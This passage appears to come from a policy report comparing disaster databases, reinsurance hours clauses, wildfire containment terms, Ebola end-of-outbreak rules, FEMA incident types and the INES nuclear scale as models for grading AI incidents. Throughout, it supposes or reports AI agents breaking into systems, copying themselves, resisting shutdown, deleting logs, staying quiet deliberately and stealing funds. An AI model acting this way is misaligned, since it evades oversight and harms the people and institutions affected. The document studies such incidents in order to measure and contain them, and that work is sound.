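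The numbers are arbitrary, but any threshold on a continuous scale excludes something just below it, and round numbers are at least easy to remember. It matters more whether an analyst's conclusions change when the threshold moves. An analyst can test higher thresholds, by counting only events with at least 15 or 20 deaths, but not lower ones, because most of the smaller events aren't in the database. That is a good reason to set an entry criterion lower than anyone currently needs.

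The village example is a strong objection to using ten deaths as a measure of suffering, because a fixed number ignores how many people lived there to begin with. A threshold per resident, like FEMA's, would easily include this event. But the example is a rather weak objection to using ten deaths as a sign that outsiders need to step in. EM-DAT defines disasters as events that local people cannot handle without national or international help, and these villagers managed with help from nearby.

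Thresholds set as a fixed number of people also become easier to meet as populations grow, much as fixed monetary thresholds do with inflation. The world's population has grown by more than half since 1988. Even if each person's risk of dying in a flood had stayed the same, more floods would now kill at least ten people, because more people live in their path.

### What EM-DAT misses

CRED acknowledges gaps in its database. *EM-DAT* (2025), by Delforge, Wathelet and colleagues, describes missing events, events with missing figures, and events whose details disagree with other sources. Economic damage is the least complete category, with figures for only about 20% of entries. For natural hazards between 1990 and 2020, EM-DAT (2024) reports that 1.3% to 22.3% of the data are missing for measures of human impact, and 41.5% to 96.2% for economic measures. An empty cell may mean that there was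 no damage or that nobody reported any, and users can't tell which. Sorting EM-DAT's disasters by a monetary threshold would therefore mean leaving out most of them.

The gaps vary with the date, size and location of the event. The number of recorded disasters rises steeply from the 1960s, but EM-DAT's *Specific Biases* attributes most of this to better reporting and recommends excluding data from before 2000 when analysing trends. Events close to the thresholds are more likely to be missing than large ones, since fewer journalists and agencies write about them. About a third of the 275 heat waves recorded between 2000 and 2024 were in just seven countries: Japan, India, Pakistan, the United States, Belgium, France and the United Kingdom. Sub-Saharan Africa has heat waves too, but researchers usually estimate heat deaths by comparing total deaths with the normal number, which is difficult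 where nobody registers deaths.

AI incident counts are likely to follow the same pattern. New reporting rules will add cases that nobody would have recorded before, so the total will rise even if the systems behave no worse. The developers and countries with the best monitoring may also appear to have the most incidents.

### Smaller events and larger losses

Unlike EM-DAT, DesInventar, a disaster database set up in 1994, includes small events. It "effectively has no inclusion criteria", according to GFDRR's *Disaster records*, a guide from a disaster-risk partnership at the World Bank. It also breaks losses down by local administrative unit, so it could include the nine deaths in the village. Including small disasters matters if their combined losses are large, and EM-DAT itself cites research from Colombia suggesting they can be. But without a threshold, the people who fill in the records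 decide what counts as a disaster. The UN version of DesInventar also depends on voluntary contributions from governments, and Delforge and colleagues describe its coverage as uneven. A country with diligent officials may look more disaster-prone than a neighbor that reports nothing.

The two databases also use "affected" differently. DesInventar includes people who suffer indirect or secondary effects, for example because public services fail, businesses close or a road is cut off. If a city's payment and transport systems failed for a week, DesInventar could count a million people as affected and EM-DAT hardly any. Many AI incidents may cause harm through lost services instead of injuries, and for those the choice of definition would change the severity grade far more than raising a threshold from 100 people to 1,000.

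Reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, keep their own lists for business use, mainly Munich Re's NatCatSERVICE and Swiss Re's sigma. Both companies mostly publish summaries and keep the underlying data private. In the late 2010s, Munich Re counted natural events that killed at least one person or caused a minimum loss, which ranged from $100,000 in the poorest countries to $3 million in the richest. This sliding minimum made a modest allowance for the greater harm that the same loss does in a poor country. Swiss Re, which also covers man-made disasters, generally required about $50 million in insured losses or $100 million in total losses, with lower insured-loss thresholds for shipping and aviation. An event could also qualify with 20 people dead or missing, 50 injured or 2,000 homeless. Across the international databases, the minimum number of deaths was one, ten or 20.

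The best-known threshold based purely on money is $1 billion, the minimum cost for an event to be included in a list of US weather and climate disasters. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), a federal agency, ran the list until May 2025. Climate Central, a nonprofit research group, relaunched it that October with the same method and lead scientist, Adam Smith (Climate Central, 2025). By September 2026, Climate Central's *U.S. Billion-Dollar Weather and Climate Disasters* listed 453 events since 1980, with a total cost of more than $3.2 trillion.

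The costs include damage to buildings, vehicles, roads and crops, as well as firefighting and interrupted business. They exclude health care, the value of lives lost, environmental damage and disruption to supply chains. A heat wave could kill hundreds of people and stay off the list if it damaged little property. Climate Central has planned to include events that cost as little as $100 million, after meteorologists suggested that the higher threshold gave an incomplete picture of the risk.

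| List | What gets an event in | Unit of record | Treatment of inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM-DAT | Ten dead or missing, 100 affected, an appeal for international help or an emergency declaration | A disaster, with a separate row for each country | No monetary criterion; gives damage in original and inflation-adjusted dollars |
| DesInventar | Effectively no minimum | Losses in each local administrative unit | No monetary criterion to adjust |
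| Munich Re NatCatSERVICE (late 2010s) | One death, or a loss of $100,000 to $3 million depending on national income | A natural loss event | Adjusts past losses for economic growth as well as prices |
| Swiss Re sigma (late 2010s) | About $50 million in insured losses or $100 million in total, 20 dead or missing, 50 injured, or 2,000 homeless | A natural or man-made event | Raises the dollar thresholds each year with US prices |
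| US billion-dollar list | $1 billion in direct costs | A US weather or climate event | Converts all costs to current prices |

A bus crash that kills 12 people meets EM-DAT's criteria but not Swiss Re's. A hailstorm in Texas that ruins $1.2 billion worth of roofs and cars without hurting anyone belongs on the US list and meets Swiss Re's criteria, but EM-DAT might not include it if nobody needed immediate help or declared an emergency. Disasters could therefore become more common on one list and rarer on another in the same year, even if both lists are accurate.

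Adjusting for inflation is the right way to compare years, but it means that a published total for the 1980s can grow decades later. US prices have roughly tripled since 1985, so a storm that did $400 million of damage that year now qualifies as a billion-dollar disaster, although it didn't at the time.

Unlike American disaster declarations, EM-DAT links the records of a disaster that crosses borders. A flood that spreads from Germany into Belgium has one identification number and two rows, one for each country's losses, so users can count it as one disaster or look at each country separately. An AI incident register could likewise give each incident one number and a row for every country or company it harmed. It would still need a rule on whether a threshold of ten deaths must be met within one row or can be met by adding rows together.

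Both EM-DAT and the billion-dollar list lost their US government support in 2025. Dunne (2026), in *EM-DAT*, reported that the US aid agency had provided 90% of EM-DAT's funding and that the database needs only about €300,000 a year. Speybroeck, Noy and colleagues (2026), in *The emergency events database, EM-DAT, must be preserved*, argue that stopping and starting such a database damages the continuity that makes it valuable. Several of them work on EM-DAT and so have an interest in its survival, but they are right that a comparison over 30 years needs somebody to apply the same rules throughout. EM-DAT was still updating its documentation in November 2026. AI incident registers will probably need the same routine, long-term funding.

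### When does an epidemic become a disaster?

An epidemic is probably the hazard in EM-DAT most like an AI system that copies itself. Both spread and have no single location, and stopping them early matters more than adding up the damage afterward. EM-DAT's thresholds also work worst for epidemics. Delforge and colleagues consider ten deaths or 100 people affected often too low for epidemics and impractical for monitoring them.

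CRED asked specialists for better criteria for epidemics. Tonnelier and colleagues drew up a list of 78 experts, mostly in infectious diseases and public health, and received 21 responses to an online survey in 2023. Twenty of the 21 agreed that an epidemic is a disaster, but respondents disagreed about thresholds. Fourteen of 20 (70%) thought that EM-DAT's current criteria did not suit epidemics, and 58% preferred criteria that depend on how deadly the pathogen is and how it spreads. But 12 of 21 did not want to restrict the database to epidemics of a certain size at all. The sample is small, and the researchers' interval for the 70% figure runs from 50% to 90%.

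The reason to set a different threshold for each disease is that a hundred cases of seasonal flu are normal for a city in a week, while a hundred cases of Ebola are an emergency. The drawback is that with dozens of thresholds, readers can no longer compare diseases by counting the database's entries, because "epidemic" means something different for each disease.

Many respondents instead emphasized disruption, especially to health care. The researchers suggest using a hospital's "White Plan", its formal procedure for managing a crisis, as a practical marker. An epidemic would become a disaster when hospitals activate the plan and stop being one when they lift it. This marker tests capacity, leaves a written record, and can be applied to a single hospital without a declaration from a president or minister. As with other capacity tests, its weakness is that a poorly equipped hospital will activate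 its plan sooner.

In June 2024 the researchers took the results to EM-DAT's scientific committee, which kept the existing criteria and recommended explaining their limitations. The study ended without a consensus on thresholds. This is discouraging for anyone hoping a panel of experts will agree on a numerical threshold for AI, because epidemiologists have far more cases to study than AI researchers do.

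Just as disease criteria vary by pathogen, AI thresholds could be lower for systems that can copy themselves or resist shutdown than for those that anyone can switch off. But doctors know roughly how deadly measles is because it changes slowly and they have seen millions of cases, whereas a new AI model may be in use for only a few months, and its developer may not know what it can do. Thresholds for a few broad abilities, such as self-copying, would therefore last longer than thresholds for particular models, which would be out of date almost immediately.

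### Where an AI incident would fit

EM-DAT has no hazard class for software, cyberattacks or AI. It divides technological disasters into industrial, transport and miscellaneous accidents, and classifies each one by the event that triggered it. If an AI system running a refinery caused an explosion that killed 15 people, the record would probably go under "Explosion (Industrial)", which has 790 entries. CRED could mention the AI system in an optional text field for the event's origin, but nobody searching by hazard class would find it. An incident without an explosion, fire or crash would most likely go under "Miscellaneous accident (General)".

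A better class may come from the Hazard Information Profiles, a catalog published by the UN's disaster risk office and the International Science Council. The 2025 edition defines 281 hazards, and the 2021 edition already included a group of cyber hazards. CRED is working to make its own classes compatible with the catalog, but Delforge and colleagues note that it can adopt a more detailed standard only if its sources supply the details.

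Many AI incidents would have difficulty qualifying for EM-DAT. Suppose an AI agent disables a region's ambulance dispatch system and 12 patients die because help comes too late. EM-DAT's figure covers deaths directly attributed to a disaster and often misses indirect ones, so somebody would have to show that the 12 patients would have lived if the system had worked. If an agent emptied ten million bank accounts, almost none of the victims would count as affected unless they could no longer buy food. The 2026 break-ins had no reported deaths or injuries, so they would be unlikely to qualify based on the number of people harmed.

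A model that had copied itself around the world without yet hurting anyone could enter EM-DAT only if a government declared an emergency or asked other countries for help. These criteria are the least comparable in the database because they depend on politics, but they are the only ones that a model's persistence alone could trigger.

EM-DAT's restriction to unintended events is also hard to apply to AI agents. If a criminal instructs an agent to shut down a hospital, the attack is deliberate and EM-DAT excludes it. If the agent shuts down the hospital while pursuing some harmless task, "unintentional accident" seems a fair description even if the agent planned every step, because no person intended the harm. The sensible reading is that only human intentions count. But investigators would then need to know the agent's instructions, and early in an incident they may not even know whose agent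 it is, as happened at Hugging Face. The same event could therefore move in or out of the database as they learned more.

The other lists would not reliably include AI incidents either. DesInventar has no minimum threshold that would exclude one, and its broader definition of "affected" would cover lost services, but a national team would have to decide to record the incident. Swiss Re's list could include a refinery explosion as a man-made disaster, whatever its cause, but a purely digital loss would fit much less naturally. Munich Re's list covers natural events, and the billion-dollar list covers only weather and climate, so an AI incident could cause $50 billion in losses without appearing on either.

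The largest incidents might not fit EM-DAT either. It has always excluded pandemics, because its small staff cannot keep updating figures for a worldwide event that lasts months. A self-copying AI system that spread across the internet would present the same difficulty. The scientific committee recommended recording pandemics retrospectively, which would help researchers but would be too late to help contain the pandemic.

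## How do emergency services record how long an event lasts and whether it is contained?

EM-DAT leaves out pandemics partly because they last for months. An event's duration, its persistence and the time people take to recover from it are separate. Suppose a pipe leaks under a kitchen floor for six months before anyone notices. The owner stops the leak in a minute by turning a valve, and a builder then spends five weeks replacing the rotten boards. The leak had a long duration, almost no persistence and a moderate recovery time.

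Disaster databases record dates, which give a rough duration. Firefighters and epidemiologists have careful rules for deciding when an event has stopped spreading or is over. Measures of how hard an event was to stop are much less common, and the closest is an American scale meant for planning and training.

### Dating a drought

The only date EM-DAT requires for a disaster is its start year. Staff can leave the start month and day blank for disasters that develop gradually, such as droughts, which have no clear first day and account for 796 of the database's records. The end date is optional for all disasters. According to EM-DAT's *Protocols*, the database manager decides manually when and where each event begins and ends, and staff review each year's new disasters early in the following year.

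A drought that lasts from 2021 to 2024 has one record for each affected country, and its losses are tied to 2021. Adding up damage by start year therefore counts all of the drought's losses in 2021 and none in 2024, even though crops were still failing then. A blank end date can mean either that the drought is still going on or that nobody has established when it ended.

AI incidents should usually be easier to date than droughts, because computers keep logs. Anthropic found its models' break-ins by reviewing the records of old test runs. But logs cover only monitored machines, and a capable agent might delete them.

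Under the emergency framework it issued in 2017, the World Health Organization (WHO) could reclassify an emergency as "protracted" after six months and give it a new grade based on how large a response it required from WHO. The label shows that people have needed help for a long time, but not whether anyone could have ended the crisis sooner, because it covers both emergencies that nobody knows how to end and those that nobody has paid to end.

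### One event or two?

Reinsurers need a stricter rule because the number of events changes what they pay. Suppose a reinsurer covers up to $100 million of an insurer's losses from each event, after the insurer has paid the first $50 million. If wildfires cost the insurer $40 million a week for two weeks, it recovers $30 million if they count as one event and nothing if they count as two. If the fires cost $200 million a week, it recovers $100 million for one event but $200 million for two, assuming the contract allows a second claim.

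Reinsurance contracts use an "hours clause" to limit the period during which losses can count as part of the same event. The period is usually 72 or 168 hours, according to the Singapore Reinsurers' Association's *Hours Clause*, but it varies with the hazard. Verisk's *Modeling Fundamental Accounting for the Hours Clause* gives typical figures of 24 hours for a tornado and 72 for a windstorm. For a flood, it gives 168 hours in the United States and 504 in Europe.

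A wildfire clause in Law Insider's *Common use of Loss Occurrence Clause in Contracts* groups into one event all the losses an insurer suffers within 100 miles of a fixed point during 168 consecutive hours. The insurer chooses the point and the start of the period, which cannot be earlier than its first recorded loss. The insurer cannot count the same loss in two events. Another contract, in Law Insider's *Exhibit 10.15(i)*, allows only one such period.

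Even with this much detail, people still argue over what counts as one event. Artemis, a trade publication, reported that some insurers hoped to make two claims for two California wildfires, while reinsurers could argue that both fell within one hours clause and were therefore a single event.

The clause was an even worse fit for COVID-19. The insurer Covéa paid British businesses that had to close in 2020, then claimed on its own reinsurance, which had a limit of 168 hours. Its reinsurer, UnipolSai, argued that the pandemic was an "ongoing state of affairs" and not a catastrophe. It added that even if the pandemic was a catastrophe, the businesses had lost money day by day between March and July, so only one week of losses counted. Covéa argued that a loss only has to begin within the 168 hours, even if it keeps growing afterward, according to 7KBW's *UnipolSai Assicurazioni SpA v Covéa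 Insurance Plc*. UnipolSai lost on both points, and the Court of Appeal upheld the decision on September 30, 2024, according to the barristers' chambers 4 Pump Court (2024). The High Court was also wary of requiring a catastrophe to be sudden, partly because "sudden" is hard to define, according to BCLP's *The COVID-19 pandemic and catastrophes in reinsurance contracts*.

The hours clause's rule about when a loss begins would work well for AI. If an agent breaks into 30 companies in one week, the months of repairs that follow all belong to that week's event. The fixed window would work badly, because a system that kept copying itself for six weeks would be recorded as six week-long events, or as one event with five weeks of losses missing. The longer the system persisted, the more the record would understate the incident. Capping an event's duration is useful for dividing up a bill, but an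 AI incident register would do better to link losses by their cause, however long the incident lasted.

### Contained, controlled and out

"Contained" is one of three terms American firefighters use for a fire that is nearing its end. In the glossary of the National Wildfire Coordinating Group (NWCG), a fire is contained when a completed control line surrounds it and any spot fires, and the line "can reasonably be expected to stop the fire's spread". A control line is a strip without fuel that crews dig or that already exists as a road or river. The land the line surrounds can still be burning fiercely. Star-Telegram's *What does it really mean when a wildfire has been ‘contained’* explains the percentages in news reports: a fire is 25% contained when the line covers a quarter of its perimeter.

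Wind can carry embers across a line, so crews do more work before they call the fire "controlled". They burn off the unburned fuel next to the line and cool any hotspots that immediately threaten it, until they can expect the line to hold under foreseeable conditions. Northwest Fire Science Consortium's *A Fire Contained, Controlled, and Out* gives a working distance of about 300 feet inside the line and notes that the work may take several days after full containment.

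The same guide defines a fire as "out" when nobody has detected smoke or hotspots inside the lines for at least 48 hours, although crews often patrol large fires until rain or snow ends the smoke. NWCG's *fire out time* is when no burning is observable, or when there is no risk that the fire will become active again and need more work. Crews must also have finished putting out and monitoring the fire, but they may still be restoring the burned land. Unlike most disaster records, the wildfire terms therefore separate recovery from containment.

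These definitions would suit an AI system that has copied itself, because they depend on whether it can still spread, not on how much damage it has done. Responders could call the system contained once every copy was behind a barrier it could not reasonably be expected to cross, for example after cloud companies had closed its accounts and network operators had disconnected the affected machines. They could call it controlled once they had also fixed the vulnerable computers nearby and deleted the copies closest to escaping, such as any with passwords to the machines that enforced the barrier. It would be out once no copy could run again.

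The main difficulty with AI incidents is finding the perimeter. A pilot can fly around a fire and map its edge, but responders who have isolated 400 infected machines may not know whether those are 90% of the total or 9%. A containment percentage would be meaningless until they had a reliable count. "Foreseeable conditions" in the wildfire definition mostly means the weather, but for AI the phrase would also have to include a system actively trying to escape.

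The definition of "out" also needs a small change for AI. A fire counts as out if nobody can see anything burning *or* if there is no risk of it starting again. The first test is too weak for AI because an inactive copy may be impossible to see, so responders should have to show that no copy could restart.

### Forty-two days without a case

Epidemiologists judge whether an outbreak is over by how long it has been since the last case, because they cannot mark a physical boundary around a virus. WHO considers an Ebola outbreak over after 42 consecutive days without a new case. The count starts when the last known patient tests negative for the second time or, if the patient has died, after a safe burial. The incubation period, from infection to first symptoms, is thought to last at most 21 days, and WHO doubles that for safety. Anyone who caught the virus from the last known patient should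 have fallen ill before the 42 days end.

Uganda declared an Ebola outbreak on May 15, 2026, and confirmed 20 cases, 15 of which came from the neighboring Democratic Republic of the Congo. WHO declared the outbreak over on August 27, as reported in Xinhua's *WHO, Africa CDC declare end of Ebola outbreak in Uganda* (2026). It officially lasted 104 days, including the 42-day waiting period at the end. The epidemic in Congo was still going on, so the declaration applied only to Uganda's part of it.

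The 42-day rule has failed before. Liberia announced the end of its outbreak in May 2015, but the virus came back twice before WHO announced the end again in January 2016, according to WHO's *Latest Ebola outbreak over in Liberia; West Africa is at zero* (2016). *A Quantitative Framework for Defining the End of an Infectious Disease Outbreak* (Djaafara, Imai and colleagues, 2020) mentions flare-ups that began 51, 68, 78 and 80 days after declarations. Survivors can pass on the virus through sex long after they recover, so incubation is not the only possible cause of delay. WHO therefore follows the 42 days with 90 days of heightened surveillance, which would have covered all four of those flare-ups.

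Djaafara and colleagues tested the rule on simulated outbreaks. They added undetected cases, projected each outbreak forward for 300 days, and counted how often new cases appeared. In most scenarios, this gave less than 46% confidence after 42 days that the outbreak was over. They proposed waiting 63 days from the last patient's first symptoms, still followed by the 90 days of surveillance. For a patient who recovers 15 days after falling ill, the proposed wait ends only six days later than the current one, which ends on day 57.

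*Optimizing the timing of an end-of-outbreak declaration* (Hart, Buckingham and colleagues, 2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion using data from two outbreaks in Congo. It estimated that when WHO's rule allowed officials to declare the outbreaks over, the risk of further cases was 0.12% in one and 0.01% in the other. If officials had accepted a 1% risk, they could have made the declarations 12 and 23 days earlier.

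Much of the disagreement is about assumptions. The estimates of Djaafara and colleagues depend heavily on how fast the disease is still spreading near the end, and some of their scenarios assume that nobody isolates the patients. One of the Congo outbreaks, in the Likati district, had intensive contact tracing, in which health workers track down everyone a patient has met, and this makes a short wait safer. But models can also overestimate the probability that an outbreak is over. According to *Exact calculation of end-of-outbreak probabilities using contact tracing data*, one model put that probability at 96% for Likati just before the second case appeared.

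A fixed wait is thus risky unless health workers find nearly every case. *Real-time inference of the end of an outbreak* criticizes the 42-day rule for ignoring this. The criticism would apply even more strongly to AI, because in an early incident nobody will know what share of the copies they are detecting.

One advantage of the 42-day rule over the wildfire terms is that it doesn't require a complete map. But it depends on a maximum quiet period, and a copied AI system has none. A copy on an unplugged disk could sit unused for years, and a capable system might stay quiet deliberately. Responders could still set a limit for particular kinds of copy. For example, if a system survives only on servers rented by the month, two billing cycles without a payment or any activity would be good evidence that those copies are gone. That would justify lifting some restrictions and moving to heightened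 surveillance, but not telling the public that the system no longer exists.

Some diseases never disappear completely, so health authorities have used other criteria to declare those outbreaks over. Djaafara and colleagues list a meningitis outbreak in Nigeria that was declared over after weekly cases had stayed below an alert threshold for eight weeks. For listeriosis, South Africa required three months without a case from the outbreak strain and a return to the usual rate of infection. If copies of an AI system became impossible to eradicate, a rule like Nigeria's might be the only realistic one.

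### How hard is it to stop?

American emergency managers sort incidents into five types, from Type 5, the simplest, to Type 1, the most complex. They can use the types to decide what resources they need and which management teams to order, according to FEMA's *Incident Typing*. FEMA's *NIMS Incident Complexity Guide* (2021) describes complexity as the "level of difficulty or resistance" that incident managers face. This is very close to persistence, closer than anything in the disaster databases.

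| Type | Resistance to stabilization | Time to meet objectives | Length of effects | Do the causes persist? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | 1 to 2 hours | Minimal | No | Vehicle fire |
| 4 | Low | Several to 24 hours | Up to 24 hours | No | Chemical spill on a road |
| 3 | Moderate | At least 24 hours | Several days to over a week | Possibly | Tornado that damages a small part of a town |
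| 2 | High | Several days | Several days to two weeks | Possibly | Wildfire among many homes |
| 1 | High | Numerous operational periods | Two weeks to over a month | Yes | Pandemic |

An operational period is the time scheduled for one set of actions, typically 12 to 24 hours. The guide's other factors include evacuations, damage to critical infrastructure, how much coordination with politicians is needed, and the chance that the incident will get worse or set off others. A Type 1 incident usually involves more than 1,000 people in the response and may lead to a disaster declaration, according to FEMA's *Type 1 Incident*.

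Resistance is only one of these indicators, so an incident's type reflects both persistence and size. The type doesn't measure only harm either, since the Super Bowl is also Type 1. The two highest types have the same resistance rating, "high", and differ mainly in how long they last and how much they affect. The scale therefore can't distinguish an AI system that is very hard to stop from one that is impossible to stop.

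Types are also hard to compare between places, because the guide lets jurisdictions with different populations and resources assign different types to the same incident. FEMA designed the guide for planning and training, not for decisions during a response. Its flawed instructions tell users to start at Type 5 and move up a level if the incident shows most of the current level's indicators. Followed literally, this rule would move a burning car that meets every description of a Type 5 incident up to Type 4. A company grading its first AI incident might make this mistake, though an experienced fire chief will ignore the rule.

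Incident typing describes how much effort an incident demands, not whether that effort has worked, so it cannot show when a self-copied AI system is back under control. The time bands would also need to change, because an AI agent could get into thousands of systems overnight and be gone by the next evening, which by length alone would be a Type 4 incident. The column on causes is probably the most useful for AI. For example, if an agent misbehaved because of a faulty permission, the cause is gone once its developer has withdrawn that permission everywhere, but it remains if copies are still running with the same goals and access, even when the network looks quiet.

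### Events without a beginning or an end

All of these rules depend on somebody knowing that an event is happening. The US Department of Homeland Security distinguishes contingent risks, which have a definite beginning and end, from persistent risks, which are always present nationally. Car accidents are a persistent risk even though each one is over in seconds. The *Strategic National Risk Assessment 2015*, the updated version of the SNRA, covers contingent risks almost exclusively, with climate change as the main exception. It includes earthquakes and dam failures but leaves out cancer, car accidents and illegal drugs. The department studied persistent risks separately.

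The assessment was meant to set thresholds that only exceptional events would reach. It gave droughts and winter storms a higher threshold than floods because smaller droughts and storms happen every year. If minor AI break-ins become routine, the same reasoning would raise the threshold for AI, and an incident that made headlines in 2026 might not reach it in 2030.

A loss of control that begins unnoticed fits neither category at first. Suppose an AI agent starts taking small sums from a bank's customers in January, and auditors find out in September. Until then, the bank sees only a slightly higher rate of fraud, which looks like background. Once the auditors discover the thefts, they count as a contingent event that began in January, so any statistics published in the summer are wrong even though the agent has not changed.

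The NWCG wildfire glossary defines "discovery time" as the interval between the start of a fire, known or estimated, and the first discovery that leads directly to firefighting. A register could record the same interval for AI incidents, as long as it specified whose discovery counts. OpenAI took months to disclose that its agent had hacked Australia's Medicare portal, so the interval could be very different for the developer and for the government.

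The end of an event is a bigger problem than its beginning, because a permanent loss of control would never end, though its beginning might be clear. An assessment restricted to events that end would leave out the worst case, which is the one a scale of AI incidents most needs to include.

### How much of persistence do the conventions measure?

The conventions cover duration and containment reasonably well, although the databases record end dates carelessly. Only the incident types rate difficulty, and FEMA did not intend that rough rating for use during real incidents. The conventions therefore measure the part of persistence that is easier to measure. Stix and colleagues use money as a proxy for difficulty. None of these rules has a grade for irreversible events, although irreversibility would be a strong reason to escalate a response.

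Duration is a poor measure of how hard an event is to stop, as the leaking pipe shows. A better measure would be the time from the first serious attempt to stop it until it is contained. For the pipe, this is a minute instead of six months. Like any measure of capacity, it would depend partly on the responders' skill, but people could calculate it from two dates and compare it between cases. They couldn't calculate it for incidents that nobody tried to stop, such as the Claude break-ins.

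## How do nuclear, health and cyber scales grade events that have done little harm?

Most events nuclear regulators handle are equipment or procedural failures that hurt nobody. A scale that counted only damage would rate almost all of them zero, including those that came close to a meltdown. Regulators of nuclear power, public health and finance therefore use rules that also account for lost safeguards, spread, or what an event could still become. Regulators can use them to identify a dangerous event before anyone dies, but applying them takes more judgment than counting deaths.

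### Seven levels of nuclear event

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) dates from 1990. Experts convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency designed it so that governments could tell the public how serious an event was. The IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) classes Levels 1 to 3 as incidents and Levels 4 to 7 as accidents, and places events that don't matter for safety at Level 0. The designers aimed to make each level about ten times as severe as the one below.

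| Level | Name | What can put an event there | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Major accident | Actual consequences | Chernobyl, 1986 |
| 6 | Serious accident | Actual consequences | Kyshtym, Soviet Union, 1957 |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | Actual consequences | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | Actual consequences | Any event with one death from radiation |
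| 3 | Serious incident | Badly weakened safeguards or lesser consequences | Davis-Besse, United States, 2002 |
| 2 | Incident | Weakened safeguards or lesser consequences | Forsmark, Sweden, 2006 |
| 1 | Anomaly | Weakened safeguards only | A minor fault with plenty of protection left |

A national official rates each event in up to three areas, and the highest rating becomes the event's level. The first area is the impact on people and the environment. For less serious events, this rating depends on how many people received a radiation dose and how large the doses were. From Level 4 upward, it depends mainly on how much radioactive material escaped. The measure changes because, according to the manual, a quick evacuation can keep everyone's dose low even after a severe accident, so a rating by dose would be too low. Measuring the release avoids a problem with capacity tests, under which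 the same event gets a lower grade if the responders are good.

The second area, barriers and controls, applies only to facilities with large amounts of radioactive material. It covers events such as a reactor core melting while the building around it keeps the radioactive material inside, which harms nobody outside but leaves only one barrier against a release.

The third area is "defense in depth", the practice of putting several independent safeguards between a hazard and the public. It covers events in which some safeguards failed but the others prevented any harm, a category that disaster databases lack.

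### Rating an event with no release

Suppose a reactor is shut down for maintenance, and a worker's mistake stops the pump that cools the fuel. The operators start a backup pump, and nothing leaks. The event scores zero for people and the environment because nobody received a radiation dose, and zero for barriers because the fuel is intact.

For defense in depth, the official first works out how bad the event would have been if every safeguard had failed. In this case, the fuel could have melted and caused an accident at Level 5 or above. The official then counts the independent safety layers that remained after the mistake. When the potential accident is this severe, the event is rated Level 0 if more than three layers remained, Level 1 if three did, Level 2 if two did, and Level 3 if one or none did. Two remained here, the backup pump and a water tank that staff could have used to refill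 the reactor by hand, so the event is rated Level 2.

The official can add one level for a wider problem, such as a bad procedure, a poor safety culture or a single cause that could have disabled several safeguards at once. If the same mistake had nearly disabled the backup pump too, the event could go up to Level 3, the maximum for an event without actual consequences. The maximum is lower for smaller hazards, such as a medical source in transit. Running reactors have their own tables, which also take into account how likely it was that the weakened safeguards would be needed.

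In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, a nuclear power plant in Ohio, found that leaking acid had eaten through almost the full thickness of the reactor vessel's steel lid. Nothing had escaped, and US regulators rated the event at Level 3, the maximum for such an event.

Counting safety layers works for reactors because engineers know what the layers are and what happens if they all fail. The method would be harder to apply to AI. A developer might count two monitoring systems as two layers, but if both rely on the same underlying model, one weakness could defeat both. Experts also disagree about the worst a given model could do, and the official has to decide what that worst case is before counting layers.

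The INES maximum of Level 3 for near misses would also be a problem for AI incidents. A model that had copied itself around the world without hurting anyone would stay at Level 3 until it did damage, even if nobody could stop it. Nuclear engineers can accept this maximum because a near miss at a reactor is usually over by the time anyone rates it.

### Fukushima's four ratings

The manual recommends a provisional rating when the details of an event are still unclear, followed by a final rating and an explanation of any difference. Japan's nuclear regulator revised its rating three times after the earthquake and tsunami of March 11, 2011, cut the power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant.

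| Date in 2011 | Rating | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| March 11 | Level 3 | Reactors that had lost cooling |
| March 12 | Level 4 | Unit 1, after an explosion |
| March 18 | Level 5 | Units 1, 2 and 3 |
| April 12 | Level 7 | The whole plant |

Critics considered this far too slow. By March 15, France's nuclear regulator was publicly describing the accident as Level 6, while Japan's official rating was still 4. The delay was partly due to the rules, which base the top levels on how much radioactive material has escaped. Japanese officials needed weeks to estimate that. By April 12, Japan's regulator put the release at 370,000 terabecquerels (a unit of radioactivity, here given as the equivalent amount of iodine-131), and a separate government commission put it at 630,000. Both estimates were above the Level 7 threshold of several tens of thousands, so the disagreement did not affect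 the rating.

The slow ratings probably did little harm to the emergency response. The government ordered everyone within 20 kilometers to leave on March 12, while the accident was still rated Level 4. Under the INES manual, the scale is for communication and doesn't replace a country's own criteria for emergency action. The slow ratings did more damage to public trust, because the jump from Level 5 to Level 7 after a month looked to many people like an admission that officials had been playing the accident down.

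INES is also coarse at the top. Chernobyl released about 5.2 million terabecquerels by the same measure, eight to fourteen times as much as Fukushima, depending on the estimate, but both are at Level 7 because it is the highest level. In 2011, the geophysicist David Smythe proposed a replacement that would work more like an earthquake magnitude, calculated directly from the release and without an upper limit. This would separate the two accidents, but it could not grade an event like Davis-Besse, where there was no release to measure.

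A rating can also depend heavily on what counts as one event. At Fukushima, the regulator first rated the reactors separately and then rated them together.

### Can INES compare countries?

According to the INES manual, it is "not appropriate" to use the scale to compare the safety performance of facilities, organizations or countries. Countries have different arrangements for publicizing minor events, and even careful officials find it difficult to apply the boundary between Level 0 and Level 1 consistently. Events at Level 2 and above are easier to find out about, but there are so few that the number fluctuates from year to year.

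This is a warning for anyone who wants to rank companies by the grades of their AI incidents. INES has a detailed manual, official raters in more than 60 countries and decades of practice, yet its designers trust it only to describe single events. Participation is also voluntary, so the IAEA can only encourage governments to share events at Level 2 or above, or of international public interest, within 24 hours if possible.

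The scale leaves out military events, security incidents and malicious acts that deliberately expose people to radiation. When the manual came out, the scale also didn't cover harm to patients from medical procedures.

### One case of smallpox

The International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds almost every country, set a simpler rule for the most dangerous events. A government must notify WHO of any event that might become an international emergency, and for some diseases a single case is enough. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), which reproduces the latest amendments to the treaty, lists four such diseases: smallpox, polio caused by wild-type virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS).

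A case of smallpox is an emergency even if nobody dies, because the disease no longer occurs naturally and its return would mean that something had gone badly wrong. The diagnosis is the only judgment required, so nobody has to estimate anything.

Other events go through a test with four questions, set out in a flowchart in WHO's *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events*:

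- Does the event have a serious effect on public health?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Does it pose a significant risk of spreading to other countries?
- Is there a significant chance that countries will restrict travel or trade because of it?

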